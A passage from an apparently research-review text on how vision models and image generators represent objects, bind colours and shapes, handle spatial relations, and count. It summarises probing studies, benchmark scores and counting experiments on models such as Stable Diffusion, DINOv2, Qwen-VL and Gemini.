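MAE is closer to a generative model than DINOv2, since it learns to fill in missing parts of a picture, so its poor score seems to be evidence against object representations in generators. Singal also found MAE's same-object signal close to chance. But in the two-dot test MAE scored 80.7 per cent, while the best network trained to label photographs scored 72.2. The ranking may differ because Li and colleagues reported each network's best layer, while Adeli and colleagues used only the last. The best layer in Li and colleagues' label-trained network was about two-fifths of the way through.

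Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2025), in *gen2seg*, tested generative training more directly. They further trained the image generator Stable Diffusion and MAE, including the decoder that turns MAE's activations back into pixels, to paint each object in a picture a single colour of its own. The training pictures had outlines only for indoor furnishings and cars. They then tested whether the models could outline the object at a given point, using kinds of object whose outlines the training had not included.

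For large objects, Stable Diffusion's average overlap with the human outline was 57.6 per cent, about the same as the 57.0 of SAM, a dedicated system trained on over a billion outlines. The smaller version of MAE reached 44.6 and the original DINO 35.0. DINO responded to objects but had trouble separating them from one another, which Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash attribute to training that rewards a network for ignoring changes in position and shape. Stable Diffusion did much worse on small objects, at 8.5 per cent against SAM's 56.9.

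The extra training complicates the comparison because it shows what a network can easily learn to do, rather than what it already does. DINO also needed a decoder from Stable Diffusion. Even so, training on five labelled kinds of object was enough for much of the ability to transfer to people, animals and paintings, which would be hard to explain if the generators had no general way to separate objects. This also suggests that MAE's weak probe result reflects where and how the network was probed.

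Joining the pieces of a partly hidden object is harder. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, fed real photographs with added noise to Stable Diffusion and trained linear classifiers on its activations for pairs of regions. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifiers scored 99.6 at judging which region was farther away, but only 84.8 at judging whether two regions were parts of one object with something in front of it, such as a sofa visible on both sides of a monitor. Classifiers trained on DINOv2's activations scored 84.4 on the second task.

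Singal matched objects for size and found that occlusion made no difference to the same-object signal. This is compatible with Zhan and colleagues' result because two patches of a partly hidden object can lie on the same visible piece, whereas their test always required joining pieces across a gap. Four-month-old infants perceive the two visible ends of a partly hidden rod as one object when the ends move together, a cue that a still photograph lacks.

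### Scene layout inside image generators

Chen and colleagues provided the first detailed evidence that an image generator plans its scenes. Besides probing for the main object, they trained linear probes to predict how far away each part of the scene was. Stable Diffusion version 1 was trained on flat pictures with no depth information, yet the probes' typical error at the last step was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best on a network with random weights.

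Both kinds of probe improved rapidly over the first five of fifteen steps and then levelled off. In one example, the depth probe recovered the layout of a hotel room at step five, while a standard depth-estimation program given the partly finished picture failed until step eleven. Also at step five, a probe on the generator scored 0.84 for the main object, while a probe on the separate network that converts Stable Diffusion's compressed image into pixels scored 0.15, so the information was not simply present in the noisy image.

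When Chen and colleagues moved the main object, they altered the activations only during the first five steps because later changes had little effect. The same method worked for depth. After they shifted the generator's internal depth map during the first three steps, the finished picture had a median error of 0.63 against the new map, compared with 1.02 for the original picture. In a few hand-made examples, they copied one object's depth into another part of the scene, and a second object appeared there. When they increased the copy's depth, the new object moved farther away.

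Other programs, rather than people, produced the reference outlines and depth maps. Chen and colleagues also left out pictures that were corrupted or had no clear main object, so their results cover tidy scenes, mostly with one prominent object.

Later work supports this timing and shows more clearly what the generator represents about the coming image. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the generator's activations as a short list of features from a large dictionary. They labelled each feature with the kinds of object that tended to appear where it was active, then used the features to predict where each object named in a prompt would end up. At the first of 50 steps, before any trace of a scene was visible in the model's output, the average overlap between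 the predicted and final positions was already about 0.26. The layout was mostly settled by the middle of the process.

The effects of their interventions followed the same timetable. Early in generation, strengthening the features for "book" in one quarter of the picture and suppressing them elsewhere moved the book to that quarter. In one attempt halfway through, the large book stayed where it was and a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book. The intervention had to be strong even early on, possibly because Stable Diffusion has connections that carry information around the altered layer.

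Newer generators show a similar limit. FLUX.1 [schnell] makes a picture in four steps, and *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that suppressing features in the part of the network that handles the prompt has a visible effect only in the early steps. When the prompt asked for a watercolour of a cat, suppressing the watercolour features in the first two steps removed the style, but suppressing them in the last two did not visibly change the picture.

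Words such as "above" influence the layout through attention. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces this to a few attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention separately. For the word "above", one head produces a smooth gradient across the picture, strongest at the top. Later heads use such signals to position the objects.

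Such a plan could still record only which kinds of things go where, without representing individual objects. When Tinaz and colleagues prompted for "an apple in a basket" and strengthened the apple features in the bottom right of the picture, the generator drew several apples there. The intervention specified "apple" and a region, but not that there should be only one.

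## Why do models attach features to the wrong object?

A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square beside a red circle. The two differ only in which colour goes with which shape. The difficulty of representing these pairings is called the binding problem, and it also arises with Greff and colleagues' apple and pear.

Suppose a network has a colour unit that gives +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a shape unit that gives +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. If the network adds up each unit's values across the objects, a picture of a red square and a blue circle totals 0 for colour and 0 for shape, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A unit that multiplied colour by shape for each object before adding would separate them. The first picture would total (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2, and the second would total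 (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2.

A network could avoid this problem by having a separate unit for every combination of features, but eight colours and eight shapes would then take 64 units instead of 16, and adding eight textures would raise that to 512 instead of 24. The network would also generalise badly, because what it learned about red squares would not apply to red circles. Units for single features work even in combinations that were absent from the training data. But all the objects in a picture then share the same units, so a network that reuses features always faces the binding problem and needs some further mechanism to track which features belong to which object.

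People seem to match features to the right objects by attending to one object at a time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) describes how people who have to answer very quickly may report a red square in a picture that contained a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call these mistakes illusory conjunctions.

### Errors on simple scenes

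Campbell and colleagues suspected that the same problem explained why vision-language models could describe complicated photographs but failed at simple tasks with several objects. They adapted tasks from human psychology and gave them to four leading models of 2024: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Ultra 1.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4v. All four are now several generations old, so the pattern of errors matters more than the scores.

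In a visual search task, the models had to say whether a picture contained a target among 4 to 50 other shapes. In the easy version, the target was a green circle among red circles, and all four models were right every time, however many circles there were. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither its colour nor its shape was unique. Accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. Similarly, extra objects slow people down only in the hard version. A model can pass the easy version by detecting any green, but the hard version requires it to link green to the L.

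The counting experiment used pictures of 1 to 20 shapes. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and fell sharply from six. Accuracy was best when every object had its own colour and shape, worst when all the objects were identical, and in between when only colour or only shape varied. Four image generators showed a similar drop when asked for one to ten animals or items of food.

Campbell and colleagues attribute the effect of variety to interference, since identical objects rely on exactly the same units. But this explanation applies the idea of binding too broadly. If all the objects are red squares, attaching a colour to the wrong one changes nothing, so the models must have failed to keep the objects apart. This failure of individuation fits the evidence that vision models have most trouble separating neighbours of the same kind.

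The third experiment tests binding more directly. The models listed the colour and shape of every object in a scene and were scored by the number of corrections their lists needed. To predict where errors would occur, Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because the first two are green and the last two are triangles. A model that binds features incorrectly could combine the unshared features, yellow and X, and report a yellow X that isn't there.

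Scenes with the same number of objects can contain very different numbers of triplets. Nine objects that cover every combination of three colours and three shapes contain 36 triplets, because each object shares its colour with two others and its shape with two others (9 × 2 × 2). Nine objects that all differ in colour and shape contain none. The models made more errors as the number of triplets increased, and so did the image generators when people judged their drawings of such scenes. Errors also increased with the number of objects.

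However, this score treats a missed object and a swapped colour as the same kind of error. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a wrong answer as misbinding only if it matches another object of the same kind in the picture. Campbell and colleagues' evidence for swaps is indirect and rests on the link with triplets.

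Another experiment presented the same objects in smaller groups. The models compared pairs of shapes that appeared either all in one picture or in separate pictures. GPT-4v named every feature correctly on 85 per cent of trials with one picture and on 100 per cent with separate pictures. Gemini named every feature correctly in both conditions, but it solved only 56 per cent of the analogies based on those shapes with one picture and 60 per cent with separate pictures. Binding errors therefore can't account for all of the models' failures.

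### Do the errors show that models reuse features?

Campbell and colleagues conclude from these errors that the models have compositional representations, in which reusable features combine to describe each object. A model with a separate unit for every combination of features would have no interference between objects and so no binding problem.

This inference is too quick, because objects can interfere without being made of reusable features. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, analyse a system that stores each item as a whole but gives similar items overlapping representations. The system sees *n* items, then sees one of them again and has to say which it was. If it confuses any other item with that one with probability *b*, and guesses among the candidates, the probability of a correct answer is

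P(correct) = (1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ) / (*nb*)

With *b* at 0.5, this gives 75 per cent for two items, 47 per cent for four and 25 per cent for eight. Reducing the overlap makes items easier to identify but weakens generalisation. At *b* = 0.1, the system identifies one of two items 95 per cent of the time, but its chance of correctly judging which of the two a new item resembles more is only 59 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at *b* = 0.5. A system that generalises by similarity therefore handles several items poorly, even if, like this one, it has no separate representations of "red" and "square". Errors that increase with the number of objects are evidence of overlap, and reusable features are only one way to produce overlap.

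In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, single letters in four colours and four shapes, and measured how similar its activations were for each pair of combinations. If the model reuses features across combinations, a red L should be moderately similar to a red T and to a green L. If it has a separate code for each combination, a red L should resemble only another red L. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. In a search task, the model's attention went mainly to shapes that shared a feature with the target, as the interference account predicts. But a red L and a red T also share most of their pixels, so a system like the one Nurisso and colleagues analyse could produce the same intermediate similarities.

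Models may also attach features to the wrong object because they don't encode the bindings at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much binding information a vision model's activations contain. They used pictures with 18 objects chosen from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Identifying which combinations were present required 39.9 bits of information, and knowing which colours and shapes were present would supply only 7 of those bits. They trained probes on DINOv2, which produces one list of numbers for each patch of a picture and another that summarises the whole picture. The best probe on the summary recovered 48.5 per cent of the information, while a probe on all the patches recovered 92.2 per cent.

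So DINOv2 encodes most of the bindings, and the summary loses about half of them. The surviving information is mostly a product of a colour code and a shape code, as in the multiplying unit above. A probe that reused one set of weights for "red" across all red objects did almost as well as one that learned each combination separately. This result is better evidence of reusable features than the errors are. Vision-language models usually receive the patches, not the summary, so their binding errors probably arise when the language model retrieves the information. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, though, a probe can recover information that the model can't use.

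### Looking up an object by its position

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced this retrieval inside Qwen2-VL, an earlier model in the same family. They gave it a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, which the model had to complete. It did so in three stages:

1. In layers 5 to 15, the words already in the caption pick up the positions of the objects they describe.
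2. In layers 18 to 21, a group of attention heads works out the position of the object that the caption has not yet mentioned. Assouel and colleagues call them position ID heads.
3. In layers 21 to 27, feature retrieval heads attend to the patches at that position and fetch the object's colour and shape.

The researchers identified the two groups of heads, position heads and retrieval heads, by copying activations between pictures. Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and the caption has already mentioned the red square. The researchers ran the model on a second picture with the objects swapped, then copied one head's output into the original run. If that head carries a position, the copied output should direct the model to the wrong place and make it more likely to answer "red". The position heads had this effect. To find heads that carry the features themselves, the researchers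 copied outputs from a picture in which an object of another colour replaced the circle. The retrieval heads shifted the answer towards the new colour.

In another intervention, Assouel and colleagues tested whether the model uses position as an index. They took pictures with four objects in a two-by-two grid and calculated the average difference between the attention keys at two positions, A and B. They added this difference to the keys of the patches at A and subtracted it from those at B. This swapped the objects' position labels but left their colours and shapes in place. When asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the object at B. The swap was 93 to 99 per cent effective in layers 21 to 28, and far less effective in earlier layers.

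The researchers averaged the difference over many pictures, so it can't depend on what the objects were. The model has a label that distinguishes one object from another regardless of their features, and changing the label changes the answer as predicted. This meets the strictest of Baker and colleagues' three standards for representation.

Binding errors occur partly because these labels weaken. The labels were less distinct when the objects shared a small set of colours and shapes. In a three-by-three grid, the model completed the caption correctly 99 per cent of the time with varied objects and 89 per cent with similar ones. In a four-by-four grid, the figures were 79 and 59 per cent. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the model's state at layer 18 with the average state from varied pictures with the same target position. This raised accuracy on similar objects to 94 and 70 per cent,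 closing about half the gap. They don't know why similar objects weaken the labels, and they studied only one model.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to five models from three families and looked for the source of the labels. Most of the position information comes from the vision network. Probes trained on object patches also detected a position in the background, in strips that run across the picture. Swapping the strips that contained two squares reliably changed the model's answer, but swapping only the squares' patches did not. When the researchers removed the vision network's position information, the language model produced a weaker version of its own. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) traces similar signals to the position tags that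 every patch receives at the start.

Cui and colleagues also strengthened the position signal across whole photographs, without giving the model any object locations. Accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose from 53 to 72 per cent in a small Gemma model and from 60 to 82 per cent in a small Qwen model. Strengthening random directions in the same way raised accuracy to only 57 and 65 per cent, respectively.

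These labels work partly like object representations, because they separate objects and group each one's features. But they stand for places in a still picture, whereas an infant's object file follows an object as it moves. The labels should also be least useful when objects overlap, and Huang and colleagues' results in DINOv2 are consistent with this. When they lowered the camera in a computer-generated scene so that objects hid more of one another, the share of binding information their probe could recover, beyond what the features alone revealed, fell from 58.7 to 45 per cent.

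### Pointing at one object at a time

If people bind features by attending to objects one at a time, models might benefit from doing the same. Molmo, an open vision-language model, learned from its training data to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object before it answers. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moves from object to object as it writes, although it was never trained on where to attend. Its attention matched the written coordinates most closely at layer 19, where a few attention heads control the search.

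The researchers could redirect this search by replacing the model's attention at one step with its attention from a later step. The model then continued from the later object and skipped those in between. Inserting attention from an earlier step didn't make it start again from there, so the model seems to keep a record of what it has already covered.

They then trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer immediately on simple tasks and another to point to each object before answering. In visual search, both were almost perfect when the picture contained one target, as in training. When the test pictures contained up to 50 targets, which ought to make the task easier, only the pointing version still did well. The direct version had apparently learned some regularity of the training pictures instead of how to search. For counting, both versions were trained on pictures of up to ten objects.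 The direct version's accuracy fell to zero on larger numbers, while the pointing version still did well up to 15.

The pointing version had more trouble with real photographs, even for numbers within its training range. It also needs training examples with the coordinates of every object, which are easy to generate for artificial scenes but not for arbitrary tasks. Still, the experiment shows that a model can greatly reduce its binding errors by handling objects one at a time, without giving up reusable features.

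### Tests of relations

Relations raise the same difficulty as colours. "A cup on a spoon" and "a spoon on a cup" contain the same objects and the same relation, so a model has to work out which object has which role. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 on 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under" and "helping". They wrote 75 prompts with randomly chosen objects, generated 18 images for each and asked 169 people which images matched the prompt. On average, participants judged only 22 per cent of the images to match.

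Some of the apparent successes probably came from surface statistics. People accepted 87 per cent of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11 per cent for "a monkey touching an iguana". A generator that has seen many photographs of children with bowls can draw the first scene without representing "touching".

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with slightly adapted prompts on DALL-E 3, which did much better. Average agreement for "on", "in" and "near" rose from below 40 per cent to above 80. To make the scenes less familiar, they reversed the prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement fell significantly, most of all for "chasing", but barely changed for "near" and "touching", which mean the same in both directions. Prompts with two relations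 were also harder. But familiarity, estimated from the probability a language model assigned to each prompt, had a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement, so it explains little of the variation between images.

### Matching captions to pictures

The 2022 benchmark Winoground tests the same ability in models that read pictures. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives the example of a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog. Both pictures contain both animals, and each caption is right for one picture, so a model can't match them by detecting the animals or by choosing the more plausible caption.

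Early models did no better than chance. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the usual scoring understates what models can do. It requires each picture to score higher with its own caption than with the other, and each caption to score higher with its own picture. Suppose a model scores picture 1 at 0.9 with its own caption and 0.6 with the other, and picture 2 at 0.65 with its own caption and 0.7 with the other. The model fails because picture 2 scores higher with the wrong caption. But the correct pairing has the higher total (1.55 against 1.3), so the model would get both right if it had to give each picture a different caption.

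Under the usual scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 69.75 per cent and people scored an estimated 85.5 per cent. Scoring by the best overall pairing raised GPT-4.1 to 91.38 per cent, partly because random guessing passes half the time under this method instead of one time in six. After correcting for guessing, GPT-4.1 still improves from about 64 to 83 per cent. The 91.38 per cent can't be compared fairly with the human score, which comes from the stricter usual scoring.

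ARO, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues released in 2023, also swaps words but provides only one picture. A model might have to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP did only a little better than guessing on ARO's questions about attributes and relations. But a language model that never sees the picture can often choose correctly, because the swapped caption tends to be absurd. A later benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses more plausible wrong captions to prevent this.

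### Drawing the right colours

Two benchmarks do the same for image generators. T2I-CompBench++ tests colour, shape, texture and several kinds of relation separately. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) lists 2,394 prompts in the benchmark's validation set. A vision-language model does much of the scoring, so its binding errors can affect the results. GenEval has 553 prompts built from templates with random objects and colours, which makes it harder for a generator to rely on familiar combinations.

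The table gives GenEval scores for three generators, where 1 is perfect. SDXL's scores come from *DraCo* (2025) and the others from *Mamoda2.5* (2026). The "expected" column is a rough estimate of how often a generator would correctly draw two objects in two colours if its only errors were leaving out an object and getting a single object's colour wrong. It is the score for two objects multiplied by the square of the score for one coloured object.

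| Generator | One coloured object | Two objects | Two objects in two colours | Expected | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

SDXL, the oldest of the three models, scores less than half of what its other abilities predict, as expected of a generator that has trouble binding features to the right objects. FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image score slightly above their predictions, which suggests that swapped colours are no longer a major source of their errors on scenes this simple. Relations improved later than colours, and only Qwen-Image shows a large gain.

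Even these scores may be too low. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making generators follow prompts more closely, used GPT-5.5 to review pictures that GenEval's automatic marker had failed. GPT-5.5 judged that 75 of 90 failures on two-colour prompts matched the prompt. The review covered only failures, so it could only raise the score, but it suggests that the best generators have little room left to improve on the benchmark.

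Its successor, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts that combine 40 objects, 18 attributes and nine relations. Developers can also train generators on prompts of the same type, as *UniEvo-VL* (2026) did with 50,000 of them after removing any that matched the official test. A high score after such training shows that a generator can handle new combinations of the benchmark's objects and attributes, but is weaker evidence about other objects and attributes.

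## How well do vision-language models count what they see?

Counting the objects in a picture exactly requires telling each one apart from its neighbours as well as representing number. In October 2026, Jia and colleagues published a test of nine vision-language models on 682 pictures: 302 computer-drawn arrays of 1 to 200 items, mostly black dots; 180 photographs of 2 to 10 objects; and 200 crowded photographs of 8 to 80 objects. The models had to answer with a single number and got credit only if it was exact.

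The table shows each model's counting range for dots and its percentage of exact answers on photographs that all nine models saw. The counting range is the largest number up to which the model answers correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

| Model | Counting range (dots) | Photographs of 2–10 objects | Photographs of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2 | 51.0 |
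| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4 | 22.0 |

All nine models were close to perfect up to about four dots, the range in which people subitize. Campbell and colleagues found that the accuracy of 2024 models dropped sharply beyond five objects. This drop now comes at much higher counts in the two best models, but at nearly the same point in most of the others. Crowded photographs are much harder than dots for every model. Even the two best models were right only about 20 per cent of the time when a photograph contained 61 to 80 objects, although many of their errors were near misses. On crowded photographs, Gemini 3.7 Flash was wrong by 3.1 objects on average and GPT-5 mini by 10.8.

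The range estimates for some models are rough. Claude Sonnet 5 and the two Grok models were tested on only four plain dot pictures at each number, and the 95 per cent interval for Grok 4.20 runs from 3 to 20. Grok 4.20 has the shortest range in the table but ties for third place on small photographs. The study also leaves out the strongest models now available.

Commercial models don't always count better than open ones. On *HoloCount* (2026), a broader counting benchmark, the open model Qwen3.5-397B averaged 76.9 per cent, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.7. Counting small sets doesn't seem to require a large model either. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a set of tests for young children, including subitizing and counting up to 12 objects. A small model they trained mainly on head-camera recordings from three infants beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the number tasks.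 But they had given it thousands of practice examples of some of those tasks, so the comparison favours the small model.

### Marking each object

A total alone doesn't show why a model miscounted, or whether it got the right answer by luck. Jia and colleagues therefore had models mark the objects they counted. A model gave coordinates, and a simple program drew a numbered tag at each point, returned the picture and prompted the model to check for missed objects and double tags. The model could do this up to six times before answering. The program did no image recognition, so any mistakes came from the model.

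The researchers then compared the tags with the known positions of the objects, pairing each tag with at most one nearby object. A paired tag is on target. A tag beside an object that already has one is a duplicate, and a tag near no object is a phantom. An object without a tag is omitted. In one photograph of 46 logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 46 tags and correctly answered 46. Of those tags, 44 were on target, one was a duplicate and one was a phantom. Two logs were omitted, so the two extra tags offset the two missing ones.

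For every 100 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash omitted 14.5 and placed 1.3 duplicate tags and 12.6 phantom tags. GPT-5 mini omitted 79.4 and placed 31.9 phantom tags. Poor aim accounts for part of this difference, because a tag that lands too far from its object counts as both a phantom and an omission. Claude Sonnet 5 omitted 78 of every 100 objects when tagging but got 72 per cent of the dot pictures right when answering directly, so its tags are a poor record of what it can see.

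On crowded photographs, the models that point accurately usually erred by skipping objects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite skipped 38.1 objects per 100 and tagged only 4.4 twice. Children who are learning to count also lose their place more often than they count something twice.

Tagging rarely made the models more accurate. On small photographs, only Qwen3-VL-32B improved reliably, from 65.6 to 78.9 per cent. On dots, Flash-Lite rose from 36 to 50 per cent, while GPT-5 mini fell from 48 to 18. No model improved reliably on crowded photographs. In 11 of 15 comparisons, models that listed coordinates without seeing the tags did at least as well as they did with tagging, so most of the models gained little from looking at their own tags.

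The tags also provide a test of two of the counting principles. A model that follows cardinality should answer with the number of its last tag. On dots, Gemini 3.1 Pro always did this and Flash-Lite did it 93 per cent of the time, but across dots and crowded photographs Grok 4.5 did it only 37 per cent of the time. Grok 4.5 may still have the principle, because most mismatches were corrections. When a model's answer differed from its number of tags, the answer was closer to the truth in 83 per cent of cases.

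To test order irrelevance, the researchers told three models to tag the same 68 arrays from top left to bottom right and then in reverse. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the same total both ways on 86 per cent of arrays, Flash-Lite on 44 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B on 24 per cent. Because a model's total can vary even when nothing changes, the researchers also repeated each order. The models then gave the same total on 87, 65 and 40 per cent of arrays, respectively. Reversing the order therefore made almost no difference to Gemini 3.7 Flash but made the other two less consistent. Flash-Lite was less consistent partly because scanning backwards is harder. When the researchers instead turned the picture upside down and let it scan normally, the extra disagreement fell from about 22 to 10 percentage points.

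A model could also estimate a total first and then draw that many tags, in which case the tags would not be evidence of how it counts. To test this, the researchers secretly changed the tags after the model's first round, either removing a correct one or adding one to an object the model had missed. After a removal, Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the missing object again in 84 per cent of trials and Flash-Lite in 57 per cent. Their final answers matched the number of visible tags, rather than the number they had placed themselves, in 84 and 87 per cent of trials respectively. GPT-5 mini replaced the missing tag only a third of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B seldom corrected the tags but almost always reported the number visible, whether the researchers had added or removed one, so it reads the total off the tags without checking them.

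Jia and colleagues conclude that for accurate pointers "the trace is the computation", but one of their own results limits this claim. When they allowed only one tag per round, Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped early and left 68 per cent of dots untagged, yet still gave the right total on 85 per cent of arrays. Evidently the model can use a full set of tags to count, but can also count in some other way without one.

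### Estimating or counting?

Most of the models are exact on the smallest sets and increasingly wrong on larger ones, like a person who has no time to count. GPT-5 mini's average error, for example, was 2.1 objects on photographs of 8 to 15 objects, 3.5 on 16 to 25, and 5.5 on 26 to 40. Each error is 17 or 18 per cent of the middle of its range, which fits the constant proportion expected from the approximate number system. The proportion rises to about a third for 41 to 60 objects, so the model no longer fits this pattern on the most crowded scenes.

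The two leading Gemini models look more like counters than estimators. To be exactly right 80 per cent of the time at 150 dots, an estimator would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.39 dots, because half an item has to equal 1.28 standard deviations. That is 0.26 per cent of the number, compared with 15 per cent in the earlier example of human estimation.

But a neural network need not be as noisy as a brain, and a system that counts but sometimes skips items can produce much the same curve as one that estimates. If one system estimated with a standard deviation of 5.6 per cent of the number, and another counted items one by one with a 3.1 per cent chance of skipping each, both would have a counting range of seven.

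| Number of items | Estimator exactly right | Counter exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 35% | 53% |
| 60 | 12% | 15% |

Jia and colleagues gave most models 12 plain dot pictures at each number. At 20 dots, a counter and an estimator would differ by about two correct answers out of 12, which could easily be chance. The direction of the errors helps a little in telling them apart, because a counter that skips items always undercounts. The models mostly undercount beyond their range, but an estimator can also be biased downwards.

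Even a direct answer may not be immediate, because many models first write hidden reasoning, which is text that they do not show. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically wrote 480 tokens (words or fragments of words) of it, and 3,146 for pictures of 150 dots. One would expect effort to grow with the number if the model were counting. With hidden reasoning switched off, GPT-5 mini's range fell from seven to two. The Qwen models write no hidden reasoning, so they are the clearest candidates for estimating rather than counting.

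The same model can also both count and estimate. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to count step by step in words, its range fell from 150 dots to 80. On pictures of 80 or more dots, it went through the dots row by row in six of its 30 replies, and all six were right. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates, which gave the right total eight times.

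When Flash-Lite used tags, it did best on regular arrays, as children do. It was right on 90 per cent of regular arrays, 79 per cent of random ones and 71 per cent of clustered ones. When it answered directly, it did best on clustered arrays (67 per cent), followed by random ones (58 per cent) and regular ones (51 per cent). It therefore seems to count when it uses tags and estimate when it answers directly.

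### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

A model can sometimes answer a counting question correctly without counting, by recalling that dogs have four legs or that the Adidas logo has three stripes. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a leg to 91 animals, changed logos and flags, and removed pieces from chessboards, then asked models to count the parts. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On animals with an extra leg, they were right 2.12 per cent of the time.

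The models' average accuracy over all seven kinds of altered picture was 17.05 per cent. This overstates their performance because one of the seven was a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Without the illusions, the average is about 11 per cent. Overall, 76 per cent of the models' answers matched the familiar but wrong one.

Removing the background raised accuracy to 38 per cent and more than halved the share of familiar answers, so the background helps trigger the mistake. The mistake doesn't always depend on knowledge of the world. Vo and colleagues also drew new grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. Models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22 per cent of the time, and over half of their wrong answers continued the pattern. Some of the pictures may be hard to judge quickly,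 since people under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

Newer models make the same mistake on similar tests. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 did about as badly as the first five. On a separate set of altered pictures in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly 15.1 per cent of the time, compared with 93.2 per cent on the originals. Almost all its wrong answers were the familiar number.

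The most recent scores come from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which used 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. Most of the numbers were kept small so that difficulty with counting would play little part. People who saw each picture for only a few seconds were right on 97.5 per cent of the altered versions. The average for 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, fell from 91.6 per cent on normal pictures to 49.5 per cent on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered ones right. Google's open Gemma-4-31B scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6 per cent.

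These figures don't show progress since Vo and colleagues' test, because the pictures differ and the main version offered four possible answers, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without options, average accuracy was 46.8 per cent. The researchers ran these tests with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four models raised their accuracy by only 3.8 points, and warning all 16 models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

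On altered pictures, 77 per cent of the errors were the familiar number. Models gave it more often when a part was missing (64 to 67 per cent) than when there was an extra one (22 to 36 per cent). Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the subject in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the familiar answer.

This is the strongest behavioural evidence that models sometimes replace counting with a learned regularity. But a model that relied only on recall would get every altered picture wrong, and these models got about half right. They evidently have some ability to count parts, though recognising the subject often overrides it. A model that answers wrongly may even represent the right count internally.

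Training can weaken the habit without removing it. Two small Qwen2.5-VL models in *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) scored zero on Vo and colleagues' altered animals. After training to count the legs of simple drawn birds and four-legged animals, they scored between 22 and 35 per cent. They improved much less on the other altered objects, so they had learned more about legs than about counting what is there in general.

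### Patterns that continue behind a box

Some tests ask models to include hidden objects in their counts. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) covers part of a regular arrangement, such as bottle caps in a grid, with a black box and asks for the total as if the pattern continued behind it. The test includes 924 photographs and 1,250 drawings of dots or squares.

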